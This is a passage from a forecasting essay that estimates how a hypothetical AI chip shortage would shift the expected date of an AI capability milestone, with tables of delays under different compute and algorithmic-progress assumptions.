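Suppose the shortage cuts AI chip production by a third for a year. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold that year, the new chips would have made up 60% of the stock at the end of it. Losing a third of them would leave the world with 20% less compute than expected, which puts compute about 88 days behind. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, would be about 40 days behind if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or 88 days behind if algorithms were delayed by 88 days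 too.

The ban could also make it more likely that compute growth falls permanently from 2.5-fold to twofold a year. Suppose the chance of this rises from 1% to 3.1%. Such a fall would delay the milestone by about six months if algorithmic progress were unaffected and by about 15 months if it slowed in proportion.

| | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from a one-time loss | 40 days | 88 days |
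| Added probability | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Average delay from a one-time loss | 4 days | 8 days |
| Delay from permanently slower growth | 182 days | 470 days |
| Added probability | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Average delay from slower growth | 4 days | 10 days |
| Total change in the forecast | 8 days | 18 days |

The forecaster's average date should move from the beginning to the middle of January 2031. The small chance of a lasting slowdown contributes at least as much to this delay as the larger chance of a one-time loss. If the leading developers outbid other buyers and avoided half of the one-time loss, the delay from that loss would fall by about half.

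The average delay is under three weeks because most shortage warnings lead to no delay, while a few are followed by a delay of months. A company that would be ruined by a six-month delay should still prepare for one.

### The larger uncertainty about algorithms

Four years of normal growth multiply effective compute about 3,200-fold. If the milestone requires exactly that increase, its date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

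| Algorithmic gain a year | Time until the milestone |
|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.0 years |
| 6-fold | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years |

The gap between the first and last rows is almost two and a half years, about 50 times the larger estimate for the warning.

That comparison exaggerates the problem for someone who extrapolates time horizons directly. Capability has grown at a known pace, so a higher estimate of past algorithmic progress would imply that past capability gains took more effective compute. The estimate of effective compute required for future capabilities would then rise too, and the two errors would partly cancel. The AI Futures Project uses time horizon data to set its requirement, so its errors would offset each other to some extent.

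A forecaster must also guess how fast algorithms will keep improving, and small errors matter. If progress slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the milestone would arrive almost five months late. Slowing to 2.93-fold would delay it by about 18 days, the same delay as in the invented warning under the more pessimistic assumption. No current method can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to detect a change that small.
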